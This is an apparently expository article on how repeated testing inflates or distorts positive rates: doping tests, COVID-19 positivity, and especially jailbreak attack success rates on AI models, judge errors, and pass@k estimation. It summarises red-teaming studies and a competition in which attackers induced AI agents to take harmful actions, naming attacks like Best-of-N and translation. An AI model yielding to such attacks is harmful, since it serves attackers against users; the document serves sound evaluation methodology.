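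Negative results also affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose a test detects half of all doped samples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A positive result from a cyclist's only sample is 50 times as likely if the sample was doped as if it was clean. Exactly one positive in eight samples is weaker evidence, because it is only about seven times as likely if the cyclist doped on one of the eight occasions as if the cyclist was clean throughout. If the accusation is that the cyclist doped for the whole race, the result favours innocence, because it is more likely for a clean cyclist (7.5%) than for one who doped throughout (3.1%). None of these ratios is the probability that the cyclist doped, which also depends on the other evidence and on how common doping is.

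A laboratory can guard against such errors by splitting each sample and requiring both halves to test positive. If all the errors arise independently in the laboratory, a false positive rate of 1% per half becomes 0.01% per sample, and the chance of a false accusation over eight samples falls to 0.08%. But if the cyclist's body naturally produces an unusual amount of the substance, both halves will contain it, and the second test will also give a false positive.

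### A judge that errs at random

The judge of an AI system's responses also has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR). If a is the true probability that one attempt succeeds, the expected one-attempt rate is

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The first term is the share of attempts that succeed and that the judge labels as successes, and the second is the share that fail but that it also labels as successes. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% and a true success probability of 2%, the expected ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

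For k attempts, the formula has to treat each request separately. A request with true success probability p receives a "success" verdict on each attempt with probability TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). If the judge's errors are independent,

expected ASR@k = average over requests of 1 − [1 − TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p)]^k.

For a perfectly safe system, p is zero for every request, so every reported success is a false positive and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − FPR)^k.

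| Judge's false positive rate | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a 1% error rate and 50 attempts to argue that testers should check a judge on the whole procedure as well as on single responses. The column for 392 attempts matches a real experiment, discussed by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers collected eight responses to every request at each of 49 sampling settings. With that many attempts, a judge that correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless responses could make a perfectly safe system look vulnerable to a third of all requests.

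The judge would need a false positive rate of at most about one in 20,000 to keep the false share below 5% at 1,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 60,000 harmless responses without an error. Checking 1,000 without an error only rules out rates above about 0.3%, and a judge with that rate would flag 69% of harmless requests at least once in 392 attempts.

Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a request has p = 1%, and a judge recognises 80% of successes and never raises a false alarm. After 100 attempts, the chance of a recorded success is 55%, compared with 63% for a perfect judge. After 1,000 attempts, both chances are close to 100%, because the request will probably have succeeded several times and the judge only has to recognise one success. When there are many attempts, a judge that mostly errs by missing successes is therefore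 better than one with the same overall accuracy that mostly errs by raising false alarms.

### Errors that follow the request or the response

A judge's errors add up differently if they depend on the text it judges. Suppose a judge always gives a false positive on one request in a thousand and is always right about the others. Its average false positive rate is 0.1%, as in the middle row of the table, but the share of requests falsely counted as positive for a safe system stays at 0.1% for any number of attempts.

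In an intermediate case, the judge always misreads one type of harmless response as a success. Suppose half of the requests lead to such a response one time in ten, and the other half never do. The average false positive rate is then 5%. Independent errors at that rate would make 92% of requests count as successes after 50 attempts, but here the share levels off at 50%. The curve would look like that of a system that can resist half of all requests, even though the system resisted them all.

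Systematic errors don't average out over more requests or more attempts, and they can distort comparisons even when each request gets only one attempt. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet their expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. It therefore misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second.

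The problem these two hypothetical systems illustrate also occurs with real ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite other researchers who found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often classified a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, and that such errors were rare on other models. The same researchers' attack also had a lower success rate on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge (24% against 40%), but a higher one according to a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

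The ranking of attacks can change in the same way. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had the highest average success rate under the keyword check (96.0%) and the lowest when the large language model scored responses against written criteria (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for final scoring only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase but don't help the attacker.

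Neither judge was consistently more lenient than the other. In the same experiment, the trained classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the large model did, but gave another attack 0% where the large model gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such disagreements don't establish which judge is wrong, because judges may also define success differently. Determining which is wrong would take independent labels for individual responses.

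### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides such labels for 6,642 responses from four open models to 100 of the HarmBench requests, under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged every response as harmful. People then rated the responses on a five-point scale from clear refusal to full compliance, and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other automatic judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss.

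The comparison covers only responses that the first judge had marked as successes, rightly or wrongly. Most attempts produce an obvious refusal, and the first judge had already removed those, so the result does not mean that the judges would do equally badly on everything a model writes. For repeated attempts, however, the responses marked as successes are the ones that matter, because a single one is enough for the request to count as a success.

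The effect was largest for the Best-of-N attack. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge. When the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful), Best-of-N had the lowest. This objection applies less to the rates that Hughes and colleagues reported for the same attack, because people reviewed every flagged response.

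Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect. If 40% of flagged responses are truly harmful, a request with one flagged response has a 40% chance of being a real success. With five flagged responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is real rises to 92%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrects its rates using the chance that at least one flagged response is real. The corrected rates from repeated sampling fall considerably in some settings but remain well above the rates from single responses. Most of the paper's successful runs contained several harmful responses. However, five flagged responses are little better as evidence than one if the judge misreads all responses to a request for the same reason.

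Together, the two studies suggest that false positives explain part of the rise in positive rates over repeated attempts, and that how much they explain depends on the attack, the model and the judge. The studies don't support a standard discount for all published rates.

### Checking and correcting the judge

Human review of flagged successes removes most false positives and is feasible even for large tests. If testers make 1,000 attempts on each of 159 harmless requests and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%, they need to read about 159 flagged responses out of 159,000. When a reviewer rejects one, the testers need to keep attempting that request to avoid the false plateaus described earlier.

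Reviewing only flagged responses cannot find successes that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also has this limitation. Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses helps only if missed successes are fairly common. If one unflagged response in 10,000 is a missed success, a sample of 500 will contain none 95% of the time, although the full set of 159,000 would contain about 16.

Reviewers also need a definition of success. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Reviewers who required working code would have confirmed fewer successes.

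*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, requiring two flags lowers the share of requests wrongly counted as successes from 32% to 6% at 392 attempts, and from 63% to 26% at 1,000. A fixed requirement therefore becomes less effective as the number of attempts grows. It also discards real successes that are as rare as the judge's errors, because the number of flags alone cannot distinguish them.

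A second judge can check the first judge's positive results, as ultrasound and biopsy do in breast screening. The benefit depends almost entirely on how often the two judges are wrong about the same responses. Suppose the first judge has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the second confirms 2% of those false positives. The combined rate is 0.002%, and 2% of harmless requests count as successes after 1,000 attempts. If the second judge confirms half of the false positives, 39% do.

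In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the language-model judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong according to the human labels. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining judge usually did too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such responses. Averaging several judges' scores did not make them clearly track the human ratings either. Language models that read the same text may be misled by the same features, whereas a biopsy examines something that a mammogram does not show.

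Testers can also drop requests that are hard to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but the resulting success rate describes only those kinds of request. Hard-to-judge requests may include some of the more serious ones.

A statistical correction avoids discarding anything. Solving the one-attempt formula for the true success probability gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

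a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction gives the right rate for both of the equally safe systems if the testers know the judge's error rates on each one. The first comes to (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 and the second to (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. If the testers know only the average error rates, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected figures are 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap between the systems grows from 14 to 23 percentage points. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack.

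The correction also becomes unreliable when successes are rare. If the observed ASR is 0.3% and the estimated FPR is 0.1%, about two-thirds of the reported successes seem real, but if the true FPR is 0.3%, none are. Small errors in the estimated FPR can also produce a negative success probability. The division magnifies these errors when TPR and FPR are close, as they would be for a judge that performs near chance.

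Testers cannot correct an ASR@k by putting it into the formula with the judge's error rates for single responses. In the earlier example, a perfectly safe system had 32% of requests flagged after 392 attempts each. With an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, the formula returns 36%, which is further from the true rate of zero than the original 32%. The formula gives zero if testers instead use the false positive rate for a whole series of attempts, which is 32%. But that rate depends on whether the judge's errors are independent, and the corresponding true positive rate depends on each request's unknown p.

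Testers can measure the error rates of the whole procedure by having people label complete series of attempts, or correct the results for each request and then recalculate ASR@k. Both methods require the verdict on every attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting published rates is often infeasible because few experimenters keep such detailed logs.

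## Unequal numbers of attempts and stopping at the first positive

Most of the calculations so far have used the same number of attempts for every item, which is rare outside planned experiments. Hospitals retest some patients and not others, anti-doping agencies concentrate on athletes they suspect, and attackers give up on one AI model and try another. When the number of attempts depends on the item or on its earlier results, a reported share can change even if every item's chance of a positive stays the same.

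### Repeat tests for COVID-19

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its COVID-19 positivity figures on tests, not people. The formula in CDC's *Calculating Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Laboratory Test Percent Positivity* (2020) divides positive tests by all positive and negative tests and leaves out indeterminate results. In its national totals for 6 January 2021, CDC (2021) reported 22,568,883 positives among 253,605,932 tests, or 8.9%. A nurse tested every week could have contributed dozens of tests to that total, and a hospital patient tested until the infection cleared could have contributed several positives.

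Repeat tests affect the three possible fractions differently. Suppose 1,000 people in a town take one test each and 100 are positive, so that all three fractions are 10%. Some of these people then take a second test:

| Second tests | Tests over tests | People over people | People over tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 500 of the negatives, all negative again | 6.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
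| 500 of the negatives, 25 now positive | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| The 100 positives, 80 still positive | 16.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% |

A company that starts screening its healthy staff therefore lowers the share of positive tests, and a hospital that retests its COVID-19 patients before sending them home raises it. Neither changes how many people are infected. The share of tested people who test positive stays at 10% in both cases, but it rises when a second test finds new infections, because it counts everyone who has ever tested positive.

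The people-over-people rate, which is the number of people who test positive divided by the number tested, also depends on the period within which officials count each person only once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people test positive one week, and the other 900 are tested again the next week and 45 are positive. The rate is 10% for the first week, 5% for the second and 14.5% for the two weeks combined.

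Accounts of CDC's advice differ. According to Public Health Madison & Dane County, CDC used tests over tests but did not recommend any one method. *Assessing methods of calculating percent positivity* (Stadelman, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that CDC recommends dividing positive nucleic acid tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, by all such tests. A practical advantage is that nobody has to work out which results belong to the same person.

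None of the three fractions measures how common the infection is, because people with symptoms are more likely to seek a test. If 2% of a town's 100,000 residents are infected, and half of the infected but only 5% of the others take one test each, 1,000 of the 5,900 tests, or 17%, will be positive. The health department in Madison gives the related warning that positivity depends on who can get a test.

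### Positive samples and athletes who dope

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a similar fraction for sport. Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, a reprint of the agency's announcement, gives 288,865 samples for 2023. Laboratories made adverse findings in 0.80% of them, meaning they detected a banned substance or signs of a banned method. For 2024, Magyar Hírlap's *WADA* (2025) reports 297,965 samples and a share of 0.78%. The newspaper calls these results "atypical", but its 2023 share is 0.80%, the same as WADA's figure for adverse findings.

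WADA cautions that several findings may concern the same athlete. A finding may also not be a violation, for instance because the athlete has permission to take a medicine. The Sports Examiner lists 2,301 adverse findings and 2,005 sanctions for 2023. The sanctions may not all result from those findings, because WADA's violation reports also cover cases without a positive sample.

Athletes in international programmes often give several samples a year. The Aquatics Integrity Unit's *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics* (2026) reports 5,345 samples from 1,786 swimmers, divers and other aquatic athletes, an average of three each. The International Testing Agency, which tests for more than 75 sports federations and event organisers, says it collected more than 44,400 samples from over 17,200 athletes in 2024, or about 2.6 each. If the athletes in WADA's figures also gave three samples each, and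 0.80% of samples were positive, then at most 2.4% of the athletes tested positive during the year. The figure would reach 2.4% only if every positive came from a different athlete. More samples also give each athlete more chances of a false positive, as in the earlier example of the cyclist.

Surveys suggest that far more athletes dope. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) reports a 2011 survey of 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. To protect the athletes, the survey hid which of two questions each one answered. Each athlete thought of a person whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly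 doped in the past 12 months.

About a third of athletes would get the harmless question, and half of those would answer yes, so about one in six answers would be yes even if nobody had doped. To estimate the share who doped, the researchers can subtract this sixth from the share of yes answers and divide the rest by two-thirds. For example, if 46% of answers were yes, the estimate would be about 44%.

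Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, report that the survey put doping at 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. After allowing for dishonest or careless answers, the researchers concluded that at least 30% and 45% had doped. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a later review, compares the estimates with the official tests at the same events, of which 0.5% and 3.6% were positive.

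In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) estimated much lower rates, 21.2% and 10.6%, from a second survey at the same events. Athletes in that survey read four harmless statements and one about doping, and reported only how many of the five were true. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues suggested that athletes who did not follow the instructions had inflated the original estimates. Ulrich and colleagues, some of whom had produced the original estimates, object that the same analysis gives a rate of only 8.6% for dietary supplement use at the Pan-Arab Games, whereas other studies of elite athletes find about 70%. They also show that the counts are compatible with doping rates of at least 36.7% and 39.9% if athletes sometimes lost track of how many statements were true.

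The counts cannot settle the dispute, because the two models fit them about equally well overall. Petróczi's model fits better at the World Championships, and the alternative fits better at the Pan-Arab Games. The supplement figure is a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates. But even those estimates are about 42 times the share of positive tests at the World Championships and three times the share at the Pan-Arab Games.

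Counting samples instead of athletes cannot explain most of that gap. The surveys asked about a whole year, while a sample can reveal only what is still detectable when the athlete gives it, and laboratories miss some doping methods altogether. If false positives are negligible and the agencies choose athletes at random, the share of positive samples is the share of athletes who dope multiplied by the chance that a doping athlete's sample is positive. A figure of 0.8% could mean that 30% of athletes dope and 2.7% of their samples are positive, or that 2% dope and 40% of their samples are positive.

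The agencies do not choose athletes at random, however. The Aquatics Integrity Unit describes its programme as intelligence-led and risk-based, which should produce more positives than random testing would. India had the most positives of any country in 2024, with 260 among 7,113 samples (3.7%), according to Reuters' *WADA flags India as world's leading sports drug offender again* (2025). The Bridge Chronicle's *WADA Report 2024* reports that the country's anti-doping agency attributed the result to more intensive testing. The agency had increased its samples from 5,606 in 2023.

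More tests alone can explain a larger number of positives but not a larger share, whereas a change in whom the agency tests can explain both. In Indian weightlifting, 6.5% of samples were positive. If the agency moved 1,000 samples from sports with the average rate of 3.7% to similar weightlifters, it could expect about 28 more positives even if no athlete changed their behaviour.

### Stopping at the first positive

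Testers often stop working on an item once it turns positive, which saves effort but makes the number of attempts depend on the results. Suppose every item has p = 0.2, and testers continue with each one until its first positive. They then divide each item's single positive by its number of attempts and average these ratios over all items. One item in five is positive on the first attempt and has a ratio of 1. Another 16% need two attempts and have a ratio of 1/2, and 12.8% need three and have a ratio of 1/3. The average is

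0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/2 + 0.128 × 1/3 + … = [p/(1 − p)] × ln(1/p) = 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.40,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is twice the true probability. An item that happens to succeed at once keeps its ratio of 1 forever, because the testers never make the later attempts that would have lowered it.

Dividing all positives by all attempts removes this bias as long as every item has the same p. An item with p = 0.2 needs five attempts on average to produce its first positive, so 1,000 items would produce 1,000 positives in about 5,000 attempts, a rate of 0.20. This also works if the testers give up on an item after a set number of attempts.

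When p differs between items, dividing all positives by all attempts introduces another bias. Suppose two items have p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, which average 0.275. They need two and 20 attempts on average to produce one positive each, so dividing expected positives by expected attempts gives 2/22, or about 0.09. The hard item has ten times the weight of the easy one because it takes ten times as many attempts. In general, this method gives the harmonic mean of the probabilities, which is the number of items divided by the sum of 1/p, and a few very hard items can make it close to zero.

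The size of the bias depends on the number of attempts allowed. The table gives the expected results for many pairs of such items when the testers stop at the first positive.

| Attempt budget per item | Positives over attempts | Average of the items' own ratios | Items ever positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 39.8% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 14.0% | 41.2% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 42.0% | 82.1% |
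| No limit | 9.1% | 42.5% | 100% |

A developer could cite the fall in the per-attempt rate from 18.5% to 11.1% as a sign that a system had become safer, when the only change was that the testers had raised the maximum number of attempts from five to 20.

Stopping at the first positive does not distort the ever-positive share at k, as long as the testers give all k attempts to every item that stays negative. The skipped attempts could not have changed the outcome, unless a reviewer later rejects the positive. The share of items that are positive on the first attempt also estimates the average p of 0.275 correctly, because every item gets a first attempt. However, it doesn't use the later attempts. The next section covers estimators that do.

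Testers may instead return to items that have already turned positive. If they split 100 attempts evenly between the two items, the expected per-attempt rate is 27.5%. It rises to 45.5% if 90 of the attempts go to the easy item and falls to 9.5% if 90 go to the hard one. A per-attempt rate therefore depends on how testers divide their attempts as well as on the items.

### An open competition

Both habits may have affected the red-teaming competition in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models. Dziemian and colleagues designed 41 scenarios for it, each with a specific harmful action that the attacker had to make an AI agent carry out. They left the four scenarios from a pilot round out of the results, and three models could not process images and therefore faced only 29 of the remaining 37. The models with the highest and lowest per-attempt rates illustrate how the different shares compare:

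| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Successes per attempt | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Average attempts per scenario | about 530 | about 320 |

The share of scenarios broken is more informative than the fact that every model was broken at least once, but it is not an ASR@k because the number of attempts varied across models and scenarios. Participants might have broken a few more scenarios on Opus 4.5 if they had made as many attempts on it as on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

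To reduce bias in which models participants chose to attack, the organisers gave the models random aliases, different for each participant, and preselected the first alias in alphabetical order. Participants could not start by seeking out a model with a reputation for weakness, but they saw how each model responded and could return to those they had attacked successfully. They could also reuse successful attacks, and one participant wrote 63 nearly identical ones that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

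Effort was also very unequal. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the others. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%) for scenarios in which agents used software tools. An interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts are nearly independent, which is unlikely when a few dozen people made most of them and reused what worked.

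It is unclear whether participants continued after a success, because Dziemian and colleagues do not state a rule for when to stop or say whether a second success on the same scenario could earn more prize money. There were 8,648 successes across at most 457 combinations of model and scenario, an average of at least 19 per combination, so attacks on many combinations must have continued after the first success, though possibly by a different person each time. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Even if every attacker had stopped after one success on each scenario, there could still have been more than 60,000 successes.

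Other evidence on this question is also ambiguous. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate on every model, as they would if people kept returning to scenarios they had already broken. But growing skill could have produced the same pattern by making up for a shortage of easy targets. Participants also made about 60% more attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Opus 4.5. If everyone had attacked each scenario until it broke and then stopped, Opus should have received more attempts because it was harder to break. Participants may have stayed with Gemini because it was rewarding, or left Opus because they were discouraged.

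How the organisers counted successes adds to the uncertainty. Only judged attempts could count as successes, so someone who kept experimenting after a success but saw no reason to ask for another verdict would have added only to the number of attempts. The organisers also removed duplicates, so the rates describe distinct texts rather than every attempt.

For these reasons, the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is not the chance of success on a typical scenario. A rate of 0.5% over 12,000 attempts implies about 60 successes, all on 13 scenarios. The success rate on those 13 would be 2% if they received a quarter of the attempts and 0.7% if they received three-quarters, with the same overall rate in either case.

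Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking still reflects the models themselves, since most models had a similar number of attackers and the success rate had no clear relation to that number. This is only weak support, because one group of 150 people could try mostly easy scenarios and another mostly hard ones. Comparing the models within one type of scenario is more convincing. In tool-use scenarios, the success rate was 8.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6% on Opus 4.5. In scenarios where the agent operated a computer screen, the rates were 16.2% and 1.1%. The gap is about fifteenfold in both, so a different mix of these two types cannot explain it.

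Small gaps are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 a rate of 1.3%. Two identical models would show the same gap if 2% of tool-use attacks and 0.5% of coding attacks succeeded against each, but tool use made up a third of the attacks on one and about half of those on the other. GPT-5.1 is even harder to compare with the rest because it was added only for the last round, which used different scenarios and more experienced attackers.

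For a more even comparison, the organisers also selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on every model, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that could not process images. Opus 4.5 again had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the most vulnerable. The rate was 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

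These rates are much higher than those from the competition because the attacks had all succeeded before. Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 attacks out of 1,000 have a 50% chance of success and the other 900 have a 1% chance. The average chance is 5.9%, and a first try produces about 59 successes. If testers repeat only those 59, about 43% succeed again. That is about seven times the average, but more than half of the attacks that worked the first time fail the second time.

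The selection was also uneven across models, with 344 attacks that had succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded on Opus 4.5. When the organisers repeated attacks on the model where they had first succeeded, at least half succeeded again on the Claude models. At that rate, about 22 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus 4.5 came from attacks chosen because they had already succeeded on it. Leaving out each model's own attacks would make the comparison fairer.

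The organisers share the full data with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. If the records identify participants and preserve the order of attempts, either institute could calculate the success rate of participants' first attempts on each scenario, then average those rates with equal weight. Decisions to stop or continue after a first attempt could not affect that average, but participants' choice of scenarios and any earlier practice on other scenarios still could.

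## Estimating the share from a limited number of attempts

Testers can estimate the ever-positive share at ten attempts by making ten attempts on every item and calculating the share of items with at least one positive. An item counts the same whether it turned positive once or nine times, so the estimate depends heavily on luck. Testers who have made 20 attempts per item can get a steadier estimate of the share at ten by using all 20.

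### Using every attempt in the record

The standard method comes from computer programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, on 164 problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k programs passed automatic checks. The share of solved problems, known as pass@k, is the ever-positive share at k with problems as the items. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

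Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100. If c of the n attempts on an item were positive, their estimate for that item is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no positive. Averaging the estimates over all items gives the figure for the whole set.

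Suppose an item was positive in two of 20 attempts. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20, and 43,758 of them include neither positive, so the estimated chance of at least one positive in ten attempts is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the growth formula gives only 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65.

The combinatorial estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average for any p. If attempts are independent, any ten chosen in advance from the 20 have a probability of (1 − p)^10 of containing no positive, and averaging over all possible choices does not change that expected value. Using the observed rate in the growth formula corresponds to drawing ten results from the record and putting each one back before the next draw. The same attempt can then be drawn more than once, so ten draws contain only about eight different attempts on average, which makes the estimate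 too low.

The table shows both estimates for an item whose true p is 0.1, so that the correct answer for ten attempts is 0.65.

| Positives in 20 attempts | Chance of this result | Combinatorial estimate | Growth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Average over all results | | 0.65 | 0.57 |

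With exactly two positives, the growth formula happens to be right and the combinatorial estimate is too high. But the tester doesn't know p, and the growth formula's errors don't cancel out, because one positive fewer than expected lowers its result by 25 points, while one more raises it by only 15.

The combinatorial estimator needs at least k attempts on every item, and the testers must fix the number of attempts in advance. If they instead stop at the first positive, the estimate for k = 1 is one divided by the number of attempts. This averaged 0.40 in the earlier example, where p = 0.2.

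The estimate also applies only to the sampling settings that produced the record. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one has to be right. A record made at the best temperature for one attempt may therefore understate the success rate achievable with 100.

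### Predicting beyond the attempts made

Measuring the ASR at 1,000 attempts on 159 requests takes up to 159,000 attempts, so researchers try to predict it from fewer. The growth formula gives poor predictions. A request with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of no success in the first 100 attempts. Its observed rate is then zero, so the formula predicts it will never succeed, even though it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

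Another approach is to fit a power law to the first part of the measured curve and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several objections. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The power law may also hold only at larger numbers of attempts than the testers made. In the paper's comparison, this method often predicted success rates above 100%, which is possible because the version it describes treats the success rate itself as a power of k. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the ASR, which cannot produce a rate above 100%.

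Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues instead fit the Beta mixture from the earlier section by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters a and b that make the observed record most probable. Under the mixture, the probability of c successes in n attempts on one request is

C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). A computer multiplies these probabilities over all requests and searches for the a and b with the largest product. A request without a success no longer counts as impossible. It counts as evidence of a low p, and the evidence is stronger after 100 failures than after ten.

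The method works even if the number of attempts, n, differs between requests or testers stop at the first positive result. Kazdan and colleagues show that if testers choose the next request using only the results already recorded, their choices multiply the likelihood by a factor that does not depend on a or b. The same argument applies to a decision to stop.

Feng and colleagues take only the exponent a from the fit and combine it with the measured ASR at n attempts:

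ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

This formula is called anchored because it starts from a measured point. If 75% of requests have succeeded by 100 attempts and a = 0.37, the 25% still unsuccessful should shrink to 0.43 times that share, or about 11%, by 1,000 attempts, for a predicted ASR of 89%. As long as a is right, an error in b or a poor fit to the easy requests doesn't affect the prediction.

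Kazdan and colleagues use both fitted parameters but distribute the attempts differently. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to the one of those with the fewest attempts. The ASR at large budgets depends mostly on how many requests have a tiny p, and finding out whether an easy request has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 is almost no help in estimating that number.

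Meir and colleagues propose almost the same allocation rule as Kazdan's. Testers go through all the items one attempt at a time and drop each item as soon as it succeeds. Under Meir's rule, they stop once every item has succeeded, whereas under Kazdan's they go on to collect further successes. After k rounds, the share of dropped items is the ever-positive share at k, from which testers can estimate the exponent. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 100 rounds take only about five attempts per item on average. However, a single false positive from the judge removes an item from testing, permanently under Meir's rule and until every other item has succeeded under Kazdan's.

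### Predictions compared with measurements

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored formula on the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge mentioned earlier. They drew 100 of the 10,000 recorded attempts per request, used them to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, and compared the prediction with the value from the full record. The anchored formula had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the growth formula. The table shows results for four of the combinations, all with the same judge. Jailbreak-R1 is an attack that uses a model trained to rewrite requests.

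| Attack and model | Measured at 1,000 | Anchored formula | Growth formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random attack on GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The average error is low partly because the measured ASR was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, which left almost no room for a prediction to be too high. On the other seven, the mean error was 2.3 points for the anchored formula and 17.2 for the method it was compared with. The anchored formula's largest error was six points, and nine of its 12 predictions were too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Feng and colleagues give mean errors of 1.8 and 9.4 points for the same two budgets without explaining the difference, so the improvement may be nearer fivefold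 than sevenfold. The improvement is also over a method with a known bias, and they did not compare their formula with that of Kazdan and colleagues.

The test extrapolated by a factor of ten on one benchmark, using two models well behind the most advanced ones, which Feng and colleagues say were too expensive to test. The predictions and measurements used the same requests and the same judge, so the small errors show only that the formula can predict the results of further attempts on known requests. The test didn't check whether the formula can predict results on new requests or whether the judge identified successes correctly.

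Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to predict how many attempts an attack needs to reach an ASR of 95%. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations in which the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The errors of up to 19% are modest, but the numbers needed were close to the 200 attempts already made. When the target requires many more attempts, a small error in a matters far more. Reducing the remaining share of unsuccessful requests to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is about 500 times as many for a = 0.37 and 1,300 for a = 0.32.

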